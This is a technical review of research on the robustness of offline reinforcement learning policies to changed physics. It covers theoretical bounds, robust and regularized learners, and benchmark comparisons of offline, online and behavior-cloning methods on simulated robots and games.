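There is a standard bound on the damage from changed dynamics. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and the old and new dynamics, $T$ and $T'$, differ by a total-variation distance of at most $d$ in every state and for every action. Then for any policy $\pi$ and any starting state,

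$$\big|V^{\pi}_{T}(s)-V^{\pi}_{T'}(s)\big|\le\frac{\gamma R_{\max}\,d}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

At each step, the new dynamics lead to a different next state with probability at most $d$. This can lower the return by at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible return. It can happen at every step, so summing the discount weights $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$ gives another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The remaining factor of $\gamma$ comes from discounting the next state's value by one step.

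The right-hand side doesn't depend on the policy. A CQL policy, a cloned policy, an online-trained policy and a random policy all get the same guarantee, so the bound gives no reason to prefer a pessimistic one. A finer version replaces $d$ with the average change over the states and actions that the policy visits, so a policy gets a better guarantee if it avoids those where the physics has changed. Pessimism helps with this only if the people or programs that made the log avoided them too.

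The bound is also very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the largest possible return is 100. The bound on lost return is 9.9 at $d=0.001$, and at $d$ just above 0.01 it exceeds 100 and no longer rules out any loss. The bound is useless for the hopper because its simulator is deterministic, meaning the same state and action always give the same next state. If a slightly stiffer joint moves that next state by a millimeter, the two outcomes have no probability in common, so the total variation distance is $d=1$, the same as if the change had made the hopper fall.

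### The ledge and the detour

A choice between two routes shows what pessimism does when the physics changes. A ledge pays 10 and a detour pays 8. The learner subtracts $6/\sqrt n$ from each estimate, where $n$ is the number of times that route appears in the log. Suppose the log comes from someone who liked the ledge, with 1,000 crossings and only 4 detours. The scores are

$$10-\frac{6}{\sqrt{1000}}\approx 9.81\qquad\text{and}\qquad 8-\frac{6}{\sqrt4}=5,$$

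so the pessimistic learner takes the ledge. Then it rains. The agent now slips with probability 0.3, and a slip pays −20, so the ledge is worth $0.7\times10+0.3\times(-20)=1$. The learner goes on taking it, since its policy is fixed, and earns 1 where the detour would have paid 8.

With the counts reversed, the ledge scores 7 and the detour 7.81, so the learner takes the detour and the rain does not reduce its return. The algorithm, the penalty and the weather are the same in both cases, so whether the pessimistic learner is cautious or reckless depends on how cautious or reckless whoever produced the data was.

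The caution it gets from the second log is also easily lost. With 7 ledge crossings in that log, the ledge scores 7.73, still below the detour, but with 8 it scores 7.88 and the learner switches, even though eight dry crossings give no information about how slippery the ledge is when wet. A learner that only checks whether an action appears in the log, as in the robust-MDP version of BCQ and IQL, would take the ledge after four crossings, or even one.

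A robust learner would have to allow for slipping in its uncertainty set. If the set allows slip probabilities up to $p$, the ledge's worst case is $10-30p$, which is below 8 as soon as $p$ exceeds 1/15. Here are the scores for a learner that allows $p=0.3$ and also subtracts the pessimistic penalty:

| Log | Learner | Ledge score | Detour score | Choice | Payoff when wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
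| 1,000 ledge, 4 detour | pessimistic | 9.81 | 5 | ledge | 1 |
| 4 ledge, 1,000 detour | pessimistic | 7 | 7.81 | detour | 8 |
| 1,000 ledge, 4 detour | pessimistic and robust | 0.81 | 5 | detour | 8 |
| 4 ledge, 1,000 detour | pessimistic and robust | −2 | 7.81 | detour | 8 |

The robust learner takes the detour with either log. As a result, it earns 8 instead of 10 on every dry day, and someone had to know in advance that slipping was the risk to guard against. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) warns that robust training can focus too heavily on a single bad case, and that a badly built uncertainty set makes it even more conservative.

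To keep the computation manageable, most sets of possible dynamics are built so that the opponent can choose the worst dynamics separately for every state and action. This is a flaw, because such a set includes hoppers whose knee is stiff in one posture and loose in the next. A real stiff knee is stiff in every posture, so the learner prepares for many combinations that cannot occur.

### Penalties that guard against changed rewards

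Another line of theory starts from regularizers, which are penalties added to the training objective. TD3+BC penalizes the squared distance from the logged action. Another common penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from those of a reference policy $\pi_0$. Several theorems show that a policy trained with such a penalty is robust, though most of these theorems concern rewards.

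Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that maximizing reward minus a convex penalty gives a policy that is also optimal for a worst-case reward, chosen by an opponent who pays for each departure from the real one. The dynamics are the same on both sides of the equation. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which changes the opponent can make. For a KL penalty of strength $1/\beta$, the opponent may subtract an amount $\Delta r(a,s)$ from each reward as long as

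$$\sum_a\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{\beta\,\Delta r(a,s)}\le1,$$

and the most harmful choice is $\Delta r=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}$. Suppose the reference policy picks two actions equally often and the trained policy picks the first 80% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the opponent lowers the first action's reward by $\log(0.8/0.5)\approx0.47$ and raises the second's by 0.92. A heavier penalty, meaning a smaller $\beta$, lets the policy tolerate larger changes.

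If the reference is the behavior policy, this is close to what offline learners do. The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, and IQL's weighted imitation has the same form. This policy also repeats the earlier pattern in the ledge example. With $\beta=1$ and the first log, the odds in favor of the ledge rise from 250 to 1 in the data to about 1,850 to 1 in the policy. With the reversed log, the policy takes the ledge only 3% of the time.

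What it would take to cover dynamics as well is clear from Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*. They let the rewards in state $s$ vary within a radius $\alpha^r_s$ and the dynamics within a radius $\alpha^P_s$, and show that the worst case is the same as subtracting

$$\|\pi_s\|\,\big(\alpha^r_s+\alpha^P_s\,\gamma\,\|v\|\big),$$

where $\pi_s$ is the list of action probabilities in state $s$ and $v$ is the list of all state values. With known dynamics, $\alpha^P_s=0$ and a penalty on the policy alone is enough. With uncertain dynamics, the penalty must grow with the values, because the harm done by landing in the wrong state depends on what the right one was worth.

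An extra 1% risk of falling lowers a hopper's expected return by about 2.5 in a posture with a value of 250, but by only 0.2 when the hopper is already tipping over and the value is 20. The loss of 2.5 is most of the 3.5 reward the hopper receives per step at 2.5 meters per second. Neither a penalty for leaving the logged action nor CQL's penalty, which only compares actions within one logged state, accounts for this difference.

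So regularization of the right form can protect against changed dynamics with little computation. On a 5-by-5 maze, Derman and colleagues' penalty gave the same values as solving the worst-case problem directly, in 0.02 seconds instead of 54.8. But the guarantee covers only small changes, because their proof requires $\alpha^P_s$ to be less than $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{|\mathcal S|})$, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. For 25 states and $\gamma=0.99$, that limit is about 0.002.

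### Does entropy help with changed dynamics?

The best-known theorem connecting an ordinary algorithm to changed dynamics concerns maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its action choices random. SAC is the standard example. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, first prove that such an agent is robust to some changes in reward, and then extend the result to dynamics. The extension has conditions attached. To do well on a reward $r$ under many possible dynamics, the agent must train on a different reward,

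$$\bar r=\tfrac1T\log r(s,a)+\mathcal{H}[s'|s,a],$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode and $\mathcal{H}$ is the randomness (entropy) of the next state. Training on $\bar r$ then maximizes a lower bound on the worst-case return. The proof needs positive rewards and dynamics with finite entropy, which excludes a deterministic simulator like the hopper's. The set of tolerable dynamics grows with the policy's own entropy.

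Eysenbach and Levine's experiments are more encouraging than the conditions suggest. In one, a robot arm inserted a peg into a hole, and an optimizer searched for the most harmful displacement of the hole. With small displacements, maximum-entropy and standard policies both succeeded nearly every time. At 1.5 and 2 centimeters, only the maximum-entropy policy still solved the task, and at larger displacements neither did. In another experiment, they moved a puck partway through an episode, and only the policy trained with the largest entropy bonus could handle the bigger displacements. They argue that the bonus makes the agent learn many routes to the goal, some of which still work after the change.

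That explanation applies less well to offline learners. As Brekelmans and colleagues note, an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a policy that picks all actions equally often. Offline penalties instead pull the learned policy towards the behavior policy. If an expert always used the same route, the penalty pushes the learner towards that route, so the learner's behavior varies only as much as the logged behavior does. The theorem therefore supports SAC more than it supports CQL or TD3+BC.

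| Result | Added to the training objective | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Husain and colleagues | any convex penalty | rewards |
| Brekelmans and colleagues | KL and related penalties towards a reference policy | rewards |
| Derman and colleagues | a penalty that grows with the state values | rewards and dynamics |
| Eysenbach and Levine | an entropy bonus, with the original reward | rewards |
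| Eysenbach and Levine | an entropy bonus, with the altered reward $\bar r$ | dynamics |

### Adding a robust update to a pessimistic learner

If pessimism and robustness are different, adding a robust update to a learner that is already pessimistic should change how it copes with altered physics. An early experiment, from *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022), comes close to testing this, although the paper presents it as a comparison of robust and non-robust learning. The paper introduced robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), the first offline robust method with guarantees for large state spaces.

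The difficulty they had to solve is that the log contains only nominal transitions, while the robust update takes a minimum over other dynamics. For a total-variation set, they rewrite that minimum so that it needs nominal transitions only:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)-\gamma\min_{\eta\ge0}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\big[\max(\eta-V(s'),0)\big]-(1-\rho)\,\eta\Big).$$

This assumes a failure state worth 0, such as a collapsed robot. In the example where the upright posture is worth 250 and $\rho=0.1$, the minimum is at $\eta=250$, and the update again uses 225. In practice, a second network learns a suitable $\eta$ for each state and action.

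Panaganti and colleagues' "non-robust" baseline is already constrained to stay close to the logged data. They call it FQI, for fitted Q-iteration, and implement it with BCQ and a close relative of it, although the name suggests ordinary Q-learning without that constraint. A generative network proposes actions that resemble the logged ones, and the learner adjusts these slightly and picks the best. RFQI has the same architecture with two steps changed, so the comparison keeps the pessimism fixed while adding the robust update.

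On Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, RFQI earned 75% more than FQI when each action had a 40% chance of being perturbed. The larger robots gave these returns:

| Robot and data | Change | FQI | RFQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, custom mixed data | foot-joint stiffness from 0 to 15 | about 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper, D4RL medium | joint damping changed by 30% | about 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Half-cheetah, D4RL medium | a parameter changed by more than 50% | 4,300 | about 5,500 |

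In the second row, RFQI's return was almost the same as on the unaltered hopper. This is fairly direct evidence that policies trained with pessimism alone could be made much more robust.

It is less clear why the robust update helped. Panaganti and colleagues searched over values of $\rho$ from 0.2 to 0.6, a setting that FQI lacks, and found 0.5 best for the hopper. In a deterministic simulator, the exact robust update with a failure state worth 0 reduces to

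$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma(1-\rho)\,V(s').$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.5$, each future step counts 0.495 times as much as the one before. This discounting would be right for a hopper with a 50% chance of collapsing every 8 milliseconds, but it doesn't correspond to any particular joint stiffness. An imperfectly trained $\eta$ lowers the target further. Some of RFQI's advantage may therefore come from planning only a few steps ahead rather than from anything specific to changed physics. The formal guarantee doesn't cover the stiff joint either, because in a deterministic simulator any altered next state is at distance 1, outside a set of radius 0.5.

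The experiment also included TD3, trained online on the unmodified hopper. Panaganti and colleagues report that TD3 did well near the nominal settings and that both TD3 and FQI lost return faster than RFQI as the changes grew. They do not rank TD3 against FQI in their discussion, and a ranking would be hard to interpret because of how FQI's training data was generated. The data came from a SAC policy trained on a weaker robot, with the motors' command range cut to 85%, and 30% of the logged actions were random, so the data was unusually varied for offline learning.

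With the D4RL medium data, RFQI performed only about as well as FQI when the changed parameter was the hopper's motor range or thigh stiffness, or the half-cheetah's joint damping or friction. Panaganti and colleagues suspect that the data were not representative with respect to those parameters. If they are right, even a learner trained explicitly for the worst case depends on what its training data contain.

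## Do offline-trained policies lose more than online-trained ones?

Offline-trained policies lose more than online-trained ones if they learned from expert data, and about as much or less if they learned from mediocre data. This comes from the most direct comparison so far, which Ayabe and colleagues posted in December 2024 and revised in 2025. Their results on mediocre data don't support their conclusion that learning offline is itself the main cause of the fragility.

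### Six learners with faulty motors

Ayabe and colleagues trained three pessimistic offline learners (BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL) on D4RL data and three online learners (PPO, SAC and TD3) in the nominal environment. The robots were the hopper (three motors), the half-cheetah (six motors) and the ant (a four-legged walker with eight motors). The ant's reward resembles the hopper's, but its penalty for effort is $0.5\,\|a\|^2$ instead of $0.001\,\|a\|^2$. The penalty is 4 points per step when all eight motors are at full torque, so an ant that thrashes without moving forward can have a total reward far below zero.

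The changed physics was the motor fault described earlier, which multiplies each command $a_i$ by $1+\delta_i$ for the whole episode. The strength $\epsilon$ is the maximum size of any $\delta_i$. The hopper and half-cheetah tests used $\epsilon=0.3$, so each motor got between 70% and 130% of its command. The ant tests used $\epsilon=0.5$.

Each policy ran without faults, with random faults and with a fault chosen to hurt it, and the published returns are averages over 1,000 trials in each condition. If $J(\delta)$ is a policy's expected return under the fault $\delta$, the two faulty conditions measure

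$$J_{\text{random}}=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[J(\delta)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{searched}}\approx\min_{\delta}J(\delta).$$

The average over random faults measures performance on a typical faulty robot. The figure found by search is similar to the worst case in a robust MDP, except that each fault is the same in every state.

(The paper's pseudocode computes the next state from the unscaled command. That must be a slip, because the fault would then change only the hopper's tiny effort charge and could never make it fall.)

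### How the search works

Ayabe and colleagues look for the worst fault with differential evolution, a trial-and-error method that needs only the returns:

1. Start with a population of random faults, 45 for the hopper, 90 for the half-cheetah and 120 for the ant (15 per motor).
2. For each fault in the population, build a new one from the most harmful fault so far and the difference between two others: $v=\delta_{\text{best}}+F\,(\delta^{(r_1)}-\delta^{(r_2)})$, with $F$ a random number between 0.5 and 1.
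3. Make a challenger by taking each component from $v$ with probability 0.7 and otherwise from the old fault. Cut components beyond $\pm\epsilon$ back to the limit.
4. Run the policy under the challenger, and let it replace the old fault if the average return is no higher.
5. Repeat for 30 generations.

If the most harmful hopper fault so far is (−0.25, 0.10, 0.30), two others differ by (−0.10, 0.20, 0.05), and $F$ is 0.8, then $v$ is (−0.33, 0.26, 0.34), which the limits clip to (−0.30, 0.26, 0.30). Over 30 generations, the method tests 1,350 challengers on the hopper and 3,600 on the ant. It may still miss the worst fault, so the returns it finds are upper bounds on the true worst-case return.

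### Results on expert data

This table averages the three learners of each kind. The percentages are retention, calculated from these averages.

| Robot | Training | Nominal | Random faults | Searched fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | offline, expert | 2,533 | 1,624 (64%) | 376 (15%) |
| Hopper | offline, medium-expert | 2,289 | 1,359 (59%) | 462 (20%) |
| Hopper | offline, medium | 1,733 | 1,389 (80%) | 649 (37%) |
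| Hopper | online | 3,039 | 2,036 (67%) | 426 (14%) |
| Half-cheetah | offline, expert | 10,814 | 7,756 (72%) | 595 (6%) |
| Half-cheetah | offline, medium-expert | 9,756 | 7,439 (76%) | 1,817 (19%) |
| Half-cheetah | offline, medium | 5,536 | 5,103 (92%) | 3,281 (59%) |
| Half-cheetah | online | 7,187 | 5,997 (83%) | 4,180 (58%) |
| Ant | offline, expert | 4,467 | 3,090 (69%) | −1,280 |
| Ant | offline, medium-expert | 4,323 | 3,483 (81%) | 1,459 (34%) |
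| Ant | offline, medium | 3,980 | 3,247 (82%) | 1,711 (43%) |
| Ant | online | 5,641 | 4,183 (74%) | 1,427 (25%) |

Two entries differ from the published ones. For the hopper trained on medium-expert data, Ayabe and colleagues report averages of 1,262 under random faults and 700 under the searched fault, but the returns of their three learners average 1,359 and 462. The second error changes the ranking under the searched fault. An average of 700 would put the medium-expert hoppers first, while 462 puts them between the expert and medium ones, which is where medium-expert policies rank on the other two robots.

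On the half-cheetah and the ant, the offline policies trained on expert data failed under the fault found by search. BCQ's score on the half-cheetah fell from 11,414 to 244, while PPO's fell from 6,822 to 5,985. On the ant, all three offline policies ended below −1,000, while all three online policies stayed above zero.

The hopper results are less informative because every policy does terribly on the changed hopper. At 2 to 3.5 points per step, returns of 376 and 426 both mean a fall within one or two seconds. The offline policies retained slightly more of their return than the online ones, 15% against 14%, but the offline average includes a weak IQL policy. That policy scored only 1,631 on the healthy hopper, though its training logs average about 3,500. It had the highest retention of the six policies, 26%, but also the lowest healthy return.

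Under random faults, the gap in retention between expert-trained and online policies is much smaller, at 3 percentage points on the hopper, 12 on the half-cheetah and 5 on the ant. The expert-trained half-cheetahs still scored higher in absolute terms, with 7,756 against 5,997. An engineer who expected random rather than worst-case motor faults on that robot would do better with the expert-trained offline policies.

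The hoppers' retention of 56% or 79% probably reflects how many faults they survive more than how much each fault slows them down. TD3+BC's hopper averaged 2,027 under random faults, with a standard deviation of 1,394 between episodes. A policy that was unaffected by half the faults, earning about 3,600, and fell early under the other half, earning about 420, would have nearly the same average and a standard deviation of about 1,600. By the same calculation, about three quarters of the faults would be harmless to online TD3, which averaged 2,706.

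### The same learners on medium data

Ayabe and colleagues attribute the vulnerability mainly to the offline setting rather than the kind of policy, because it appeared in all three offline learners, whether their policies were stochastic or deterministic. But the deficit disappeared when the same three learners trained offline on medium data. The medium-trained half-cheetahs retained 59% of their return under the searched fault, against 58% for the online ones and 6% for the expert-trained ones. On the hopper and the ant, the medium-trained policies retained a larger share than the online ones. They also earned more in absolute terms, with 649 against 426 on the hopper and 1,711 against 1,427 on the ant. The absolute figures matter for the ant because its returns can be negative.

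Under random faults, expert-trained policies retained the least of their performance on all three robots. Online policies came next, and medium-trained policies retained the most, 7 to 13 percentage points more than the online ones.

The averages mix learners that differ in many ways. PPO, for example, uses a network with two layers of 64 units, where SAC and TD3 use 256, and it accounts for much of the online advantage on the half-cheetah and the ant. TD3 and TD3+BC are the closest pair. Ayabe and colleagues ran both from the same software library with the same network size, learning rate and batch size, so apart from the cloning term they differ mostly in where their data came from. These are their returns under the searched fault:

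| Policy | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, expert data | 424 (12%) | 1,227 (10%) | −1,209 |
| TD3+BC, medium data | 741 (38%) | 3,568 (62%) | 1,206 (29%) |
| TD3, online | 487 (14%) | 3,713 (52%) | 685 (13%) |

With medium data, the pessimistic policy retained more of its return than the online one on all three robots, which we would not expect if the cloning term alone made policies fragile. But this doesn't show that pessimism helps, because the two policies also learned from different data and the pessimistic one had a lower nominal return on each robot.

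### Is it the speed or the data?

Expert policies are usually faster than medium ones, and their logs contain less variety. Either could explain why expert-trained policies break.

Speed is a plausible cause of the losses on the half-cheetah. The expert-trained policies earned about 10.8 points per step, mostly for speed, against 7.2 for the online ones and 5.5 for the medium-trained ones, and a faster runner has less time to correct a bad stride. The fault also multiplies the command, giving a torque error of $\delta_i a_i$, so it disturbs a policy more if that policy runs its motors hard. With $\delta_i = 0.3$, the error is 0.3 for a motor at full command but only 0.09 for one at 30%. Across the four half-cheetah groups, those with higher nominal returns retained less, with the fastest retaining 6%, the next 19%, and the two slowest 58% and 59%.

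The individual policies fit this explanation less well. IQL trained on medium-expert data had a return of 6,974 on the healthy half-cheetah, about the same as PPO's 6,822 and online TD3's 7,076. Under the searched fault, IQL retained 29% of that return, while PPO retained 88% of its own and TD3 52%. An offline policy could therefore be more fragile than online policies with about the same nominal return.

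On the ant, speed explains very little. Switching from expert to medium-expert data, which adds less skilled behavior to the log, lowered the nominal return by only 3%, from 4,467 to 4,323, but raised the return under the searched fault from −1,280 to 1,459. With no fault, the online ants did better than any of the offline ones, and they still did much better than the expert-trained ones under the searched fault.

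Ayabe and colleagues favor coverage as the explanation and tried to measure it. They pooled the expert and medium logs for each robot, sorted all state-action pairs into 100 clusters, and checked how evenly each log filled the clusters. The medium log was spread more evenly on the half-cheetah and the ant, but the two logs looked nearly identical on the hopper. They point out that medium data also helped more on the half-cheetah and the ant, as one would expect if coverage were the cause.

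It still helped on the hopper, where retention under the searched fault rose from 15% to 37% with almost no difference in measured coverage. Either the medium hopper's slower gait is easier to keep upright, or 100 clusters are too coarse to show the differences in coverage that matter. The second explanation is plausible because, if each fall in the medium log takes 20 steps, falling makes up only 2 to 4% of its million transitions. A cluster analysis could easily miss these transitions even if the learner might learn from them.

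A follow-up experiment separates the effect of speed from that of offline training more cleanly. As a control, *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) continued training the expert-trained TD3+BC policies online for a million steps on healthy robots, without the cloning term. The half-cheetah's normalized score without faults stayed about the same (96.6 before, 92.7 after), while its score under searched faults rose from 12.1 to 41.0. The ant's score under searched faults rose from −21.0 to 32.9, also with no loss in its score without faults. The hopper's score under searched faults barely changed, from 13.7 to 16.7.

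So a half-cheetah can be fast without being as fragile as the offline-trained one was. But the extra training both removed the pessimism and added new experience, so we can't tell which helped. The final test would also overstate the gain if its faults were tailored to the original policies rather than the retrained ones.

The missing experiment would train an offline learner on a log of everything an online learner experienced during training. Both would then have the same data, so any remaining difference would come from how they learn. Ayabe and colleagues used three datasets, none of which contains an online learner's early failures. They also left out CQL and behavior cloning. Without a cloned policy trained on the same logs, their comparison can't separate the effect of pessimism from that of imitating an expert.

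### How the test conditions affect the comparison

The search finds a different fault for each policy, which is right for a worst-case test but means that no two policies were tested on the same robot. One half-cheetah might have a weak back leg and another an overpowered front leg. The results therefore don't show which policy would do better on a given broken robot. Random faults are better evidence for that, because every policy faces the same distribution of faults.

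The choice of strength also matters, because the comparison with online learners uses values of $\epsilon$ already known to make expert-trained offline policies fail. Ayabe and colleagues tested offline policies at values from 0.1 to 0.5 and chose the settings from the results on expert data. They chose 0.3 for the hopper and the half-cheetah because the losses level off around there, and 0.5 for the ant because its return had fallen below zero. Medium-trained policies declined more gradually.

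In a later experiment in the same paper, at a strength of 0.3, the expert-trained ants averaged 1,689 under the searched fault, or 38% of their nominal return, instead of −1,280. The paper has no matching figures for online ants, so the size of the gap at that strength is unknown. The two kinds of learner could perform similarly under moderate faults and diverge only under severe ones.

### Logged actions with the wrong consequences

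Online learners often become more robust by training with faults. Ayabe and colleagues tried to imitate this offline by applying random faults, or faults found by search, to the actions in the expert logs and retraining the three offline learners on the altered logs. They used a fault strength of 0.3 for all robots because the ant robots did not train well enough at 0.5.

| Robot | Expert log | Nominal | Random faults | Searched fault |
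|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | unaltered | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | random changes | 2,525 | 1,619 | 444 |
| Hopper | searched changes | 454 | 523 | 333 |
| Half-cheetah | unaltered | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| Half-cheetah | random changes | 8,687 | 6,260 | 437 |
| Half-cheetah | searched changes | 857 | 1,805 | 21 |
| Ant | unaltered | 4,467 | 4,008 | 1,689 |
| Ant | random changes | 4,438 | 3,982 | 2,036 |
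| Ant | searched changes | 1,069 | 1,459 | 233 |

Random changes to the logged actions made little difference, except that IQL's score on the half-cheetah fell from 9,316 to 3,618 in the nominal environment. Changes found by search made the policies perform very badly even on healthy robots. Ayabe and colleagues explain that the altered logs lack the true outcomes of the altered actions, so the learners could not find out which corrections work.

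The form of the altered records explains why the searched changes did active harm. An original record $(s,a,r,s')$ becomes $(s,(1+\delta)\,a,r,s')$, with the old reward and next state. This record is false for the healthy robot but, apart from the effort penalty in the reward, true for a robot whose motors are scaled by $1/(1+\delta)$, because the command $(1+\delta)\,a$ produces the original torque there. A weak-motor fault has $\delta<0$, so altering the log with one trains the policy for a robot with strong motors.

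If a motor has $\delta=-0.3$ and the altered log applies that fault throughout, the policy learns to command $0.7a$ where the expert commanded $a$. On a healthy robot, the motor then produces too little torque, just as a faulty motor does under the original policy. On the faulty robot, the two reductions multiply and the motor produces $0.49a$. To compensate for the fault, the policy should have learned to command $a/0.7\approx1.43a$.

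The returns fit this account fairly well. On healthy robots, policies trained on the searched changes earned 454, 857 and 1,069, which is of the same order as the original policies' returns under the searched fault (376, 595 and 1,689). On all three robots, the policies trained on the searched changes also did better with random faults than with none, presumably because some faults cancel part of the distortion they had learned. Random changes scale the actions up as often as down, so they hardly alter the average action for a given state, and TD3+BC's cloning term pulls the policy towards that average. With random changes in its training data, TD3+BC's hopper policy earned 3,594 instead of 3,597.

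Dividing the logged actions by $1+\delta$ would give true records of the faulty robot, as long as the results stay within the command limits. Training on these records might not help much by itself. If $\delta$ is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3, the average of $1/(1+\delta)$ is about 1.03, so a policy that imitates the average record would raise its commands by only about 3%. To do better, the policy would need information about which fault the robot has.

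### Tests with altered mass, friction or gravity

Newer work gives few figures comparing offline and online learners under physics changes other than motor strength. Chen and colleagues come closest. They test two offline learners (IQL and TD3+BC, trained on medium data) and two online ones (PPO and SAC) under the same changes in gravity, body shape and motor strength, with five training runs each. However, they show individual learners' scores only in charts, and their printed average for standard learners combines offline and online ones. Their locomotion tests also use only medium data, the condition in which Ayabe and colleagues' offline policies had no deficit, so these tests would not reveal the fragility that came with expert data.

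Other recent tests leave out online learners. *GEM* (2026) scales the robots' body masses at test time and compares its offline method with behavior cloning. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) alters joints and body shapes at three levels of severity and compares its method only with two other offline methods.

*FlowDPG* (2026) also compares a robot manipulation policy before and after online training, though it tests passing disturbances rather than lasting changes in physics. The offline-trained policy handles a small case and the pods that fit into it, and the researchers interfere partway through, for example by putting a grasped object back in its tray. After further training online, the policy recovered from that disturbance in 92% of trials, up from 78%. When the researchers reversed the case's open or closed state, recovery rose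 from 82% to 94%. With 50 trials per disturbance, these gains are seven and six additional successes. The offline policy was weakest when the researchers reshuffled the tray while the arm was already reaching for it, a situation absent from the demonstrations. Online training helped most with this disturbance.

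## Do pessimistic learners lose more or less than behavior cloning?

Almost no studies have compared pessimistic learners with behavior cloning under changed physics. The closest evidence comes from tests on unseen game levels, tasks and starting positions, where cloning does better in some studies and pessimistic reinforcement learning in others.

CQL, IQL and TD3+BC all become behavior cloning at one extreme of their settings, so cloning can be treated as the extreme of pessimism. If pessimism itself made policies fragile, policies closer to cloning should do worse outside their data, but the experiments on unseen game levels found nearly the opposite.

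### Does the amount of pessimism matter?

In July 2026, Weltevrede and colleagues argued that the amount of pessimism matters less than whether it treats equivalent situations alike. Their test environment is a two-jointed arm whose shoulder sits somewhere on a circle and whose hand must reach the center. Rotating the whole scene changes the numbers that describe the state, but the same joint torques still work. A value function respects this symmetry if it gives the same values to the same posture at every rotation. They train the policy at four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and then test it at new ones.

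Their theorems are about very wide networks that learn to reproduce a given set of pessimistic values. If the values are symmetric and the best action beats the others by a large enough margin, the policy is optimal at the new positions with high probability. The required margin depends on the network and the training states, but not on how far the pessimistic values fall below the true ones.

They also prove that mild pessimism with the wrong structure can do worse than extreme pessimism with the right one. The proof uses an agent that starts on a circle and has three actions. "Stop" ends the episode and pays 1, while the two "wait" actions change nothing and pay nothing. With $\gamma=0.95$, the true values are 1, 0.95 and 0.95 everywhere. These are the training values for $u=1$:

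| Starting position | Stop | Wait A | Wait B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 90° | 1 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 180° | 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 270° | 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

These values are all pessimistic at the training positions, where "stop" is always the best action. Plotted against each other, the two waiting values at these positions form the corners of a square, and a network that rotates smoothly from one corner to the next follows the circle through them. Halfway between 0° and 90°, that circle gives "wait B" a value of about 1.16, which is too high, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing.

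Weltevrede and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on symmetric and asymmetric values for the arm, where the best possible return is about 1. These are average returns over 50 runs:

| Values and test positions | $u=0.01$ | $u=0.1$ | $u=1$ | $u=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Symmetric, new positions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric, training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
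| Asymmetric, new positions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The second row probably improved because the researchers built the symmetric values by subtracting $u$ from every action except the best one, so more pessimism also widened the gap between right and wrong actions. An offline learner isn't told which action is best. It lowers the values of actions missing from the log, and those are the wrong actions only if an expert produced the log. In the last row, the policy also did badly at the positions it trained on, so some of the drop to 0.23 isn't a failure to generalize.

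In real offline learning, whether the pessimism is symmetric depends on the logged data. Suppose the data came from an expert at one shoulder position and from a noisy controller at another. CQL would lower its value estimates for most of the possible torques at the first position and for few at the second, although the arm's task is the same.

The researchers also ran IQL and CQL on small logs from a single shoulder position. With expert data, both earned the full return at that position but only 0.49 and 0.54 at new ones. Adding copies of the data rotated in 90-degree steps raised IQL to 0.94. Penalizing the policy for responding differently to a state and its rotated copy raised it to 0.98. This penalty helped IQL more when the log contained 60% random actions. IQL then scored 0.32 without rotated data, 0.61 with it and 0.85 with the penalty, while CQL scored 0.60 with either method. Applying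 the penalty only to IQL's value functions hardly helped, because the finished policy doesn't use them.

This method doesn't apply to a stiff joint because it requires a known transformation that leaves the best action unchanged, and no such transformation exists from a healthy hopper to one with a stiff joint. The study also covers only one task and has no behavior cloning baseline. It does show that a policy can be very pessimistic and still generalize, so one can't infer fragility from the amount of pessimism alone.

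### Cloning on unseen game levels

The best-known evidence against pessimistic learners in new environments comes from *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in December 2023. The paper compared behavior cloning with BCQ, CQL and IQL on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that can generate any number of levels. For each game, a trained PPO policy produced a million transitions on 200 levels. The researchers tuned the offline learners on 50 other levels and tested them on 100 new ones.

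With these expert logs, cloning clearly beat all three pessimistic learners on both training and new levels, and online PPO beat every offline method. The researchers then replaced half of each log with data from a PPO policy that was half as good as the expert. Cloning still did best on new levels, even though rewards, which it ignores, should help identify the better half. Cloning also scored higher than CQL and BCQ on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, when trained on human demonstrations and tested on new instructions.

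Cloning already had much of its lead on the training levels. With the mixed logs, every method's score dropped by about the same amount from training levels to new ones, so a method with a higher training score kept a larger share of it. IQL in particular had trouble learning from many levels at once. When the researchers trained and tested on a single level with mixed data, the pessimistic learners matched or beat cloning in most games, which suggests they were implemented correctly.

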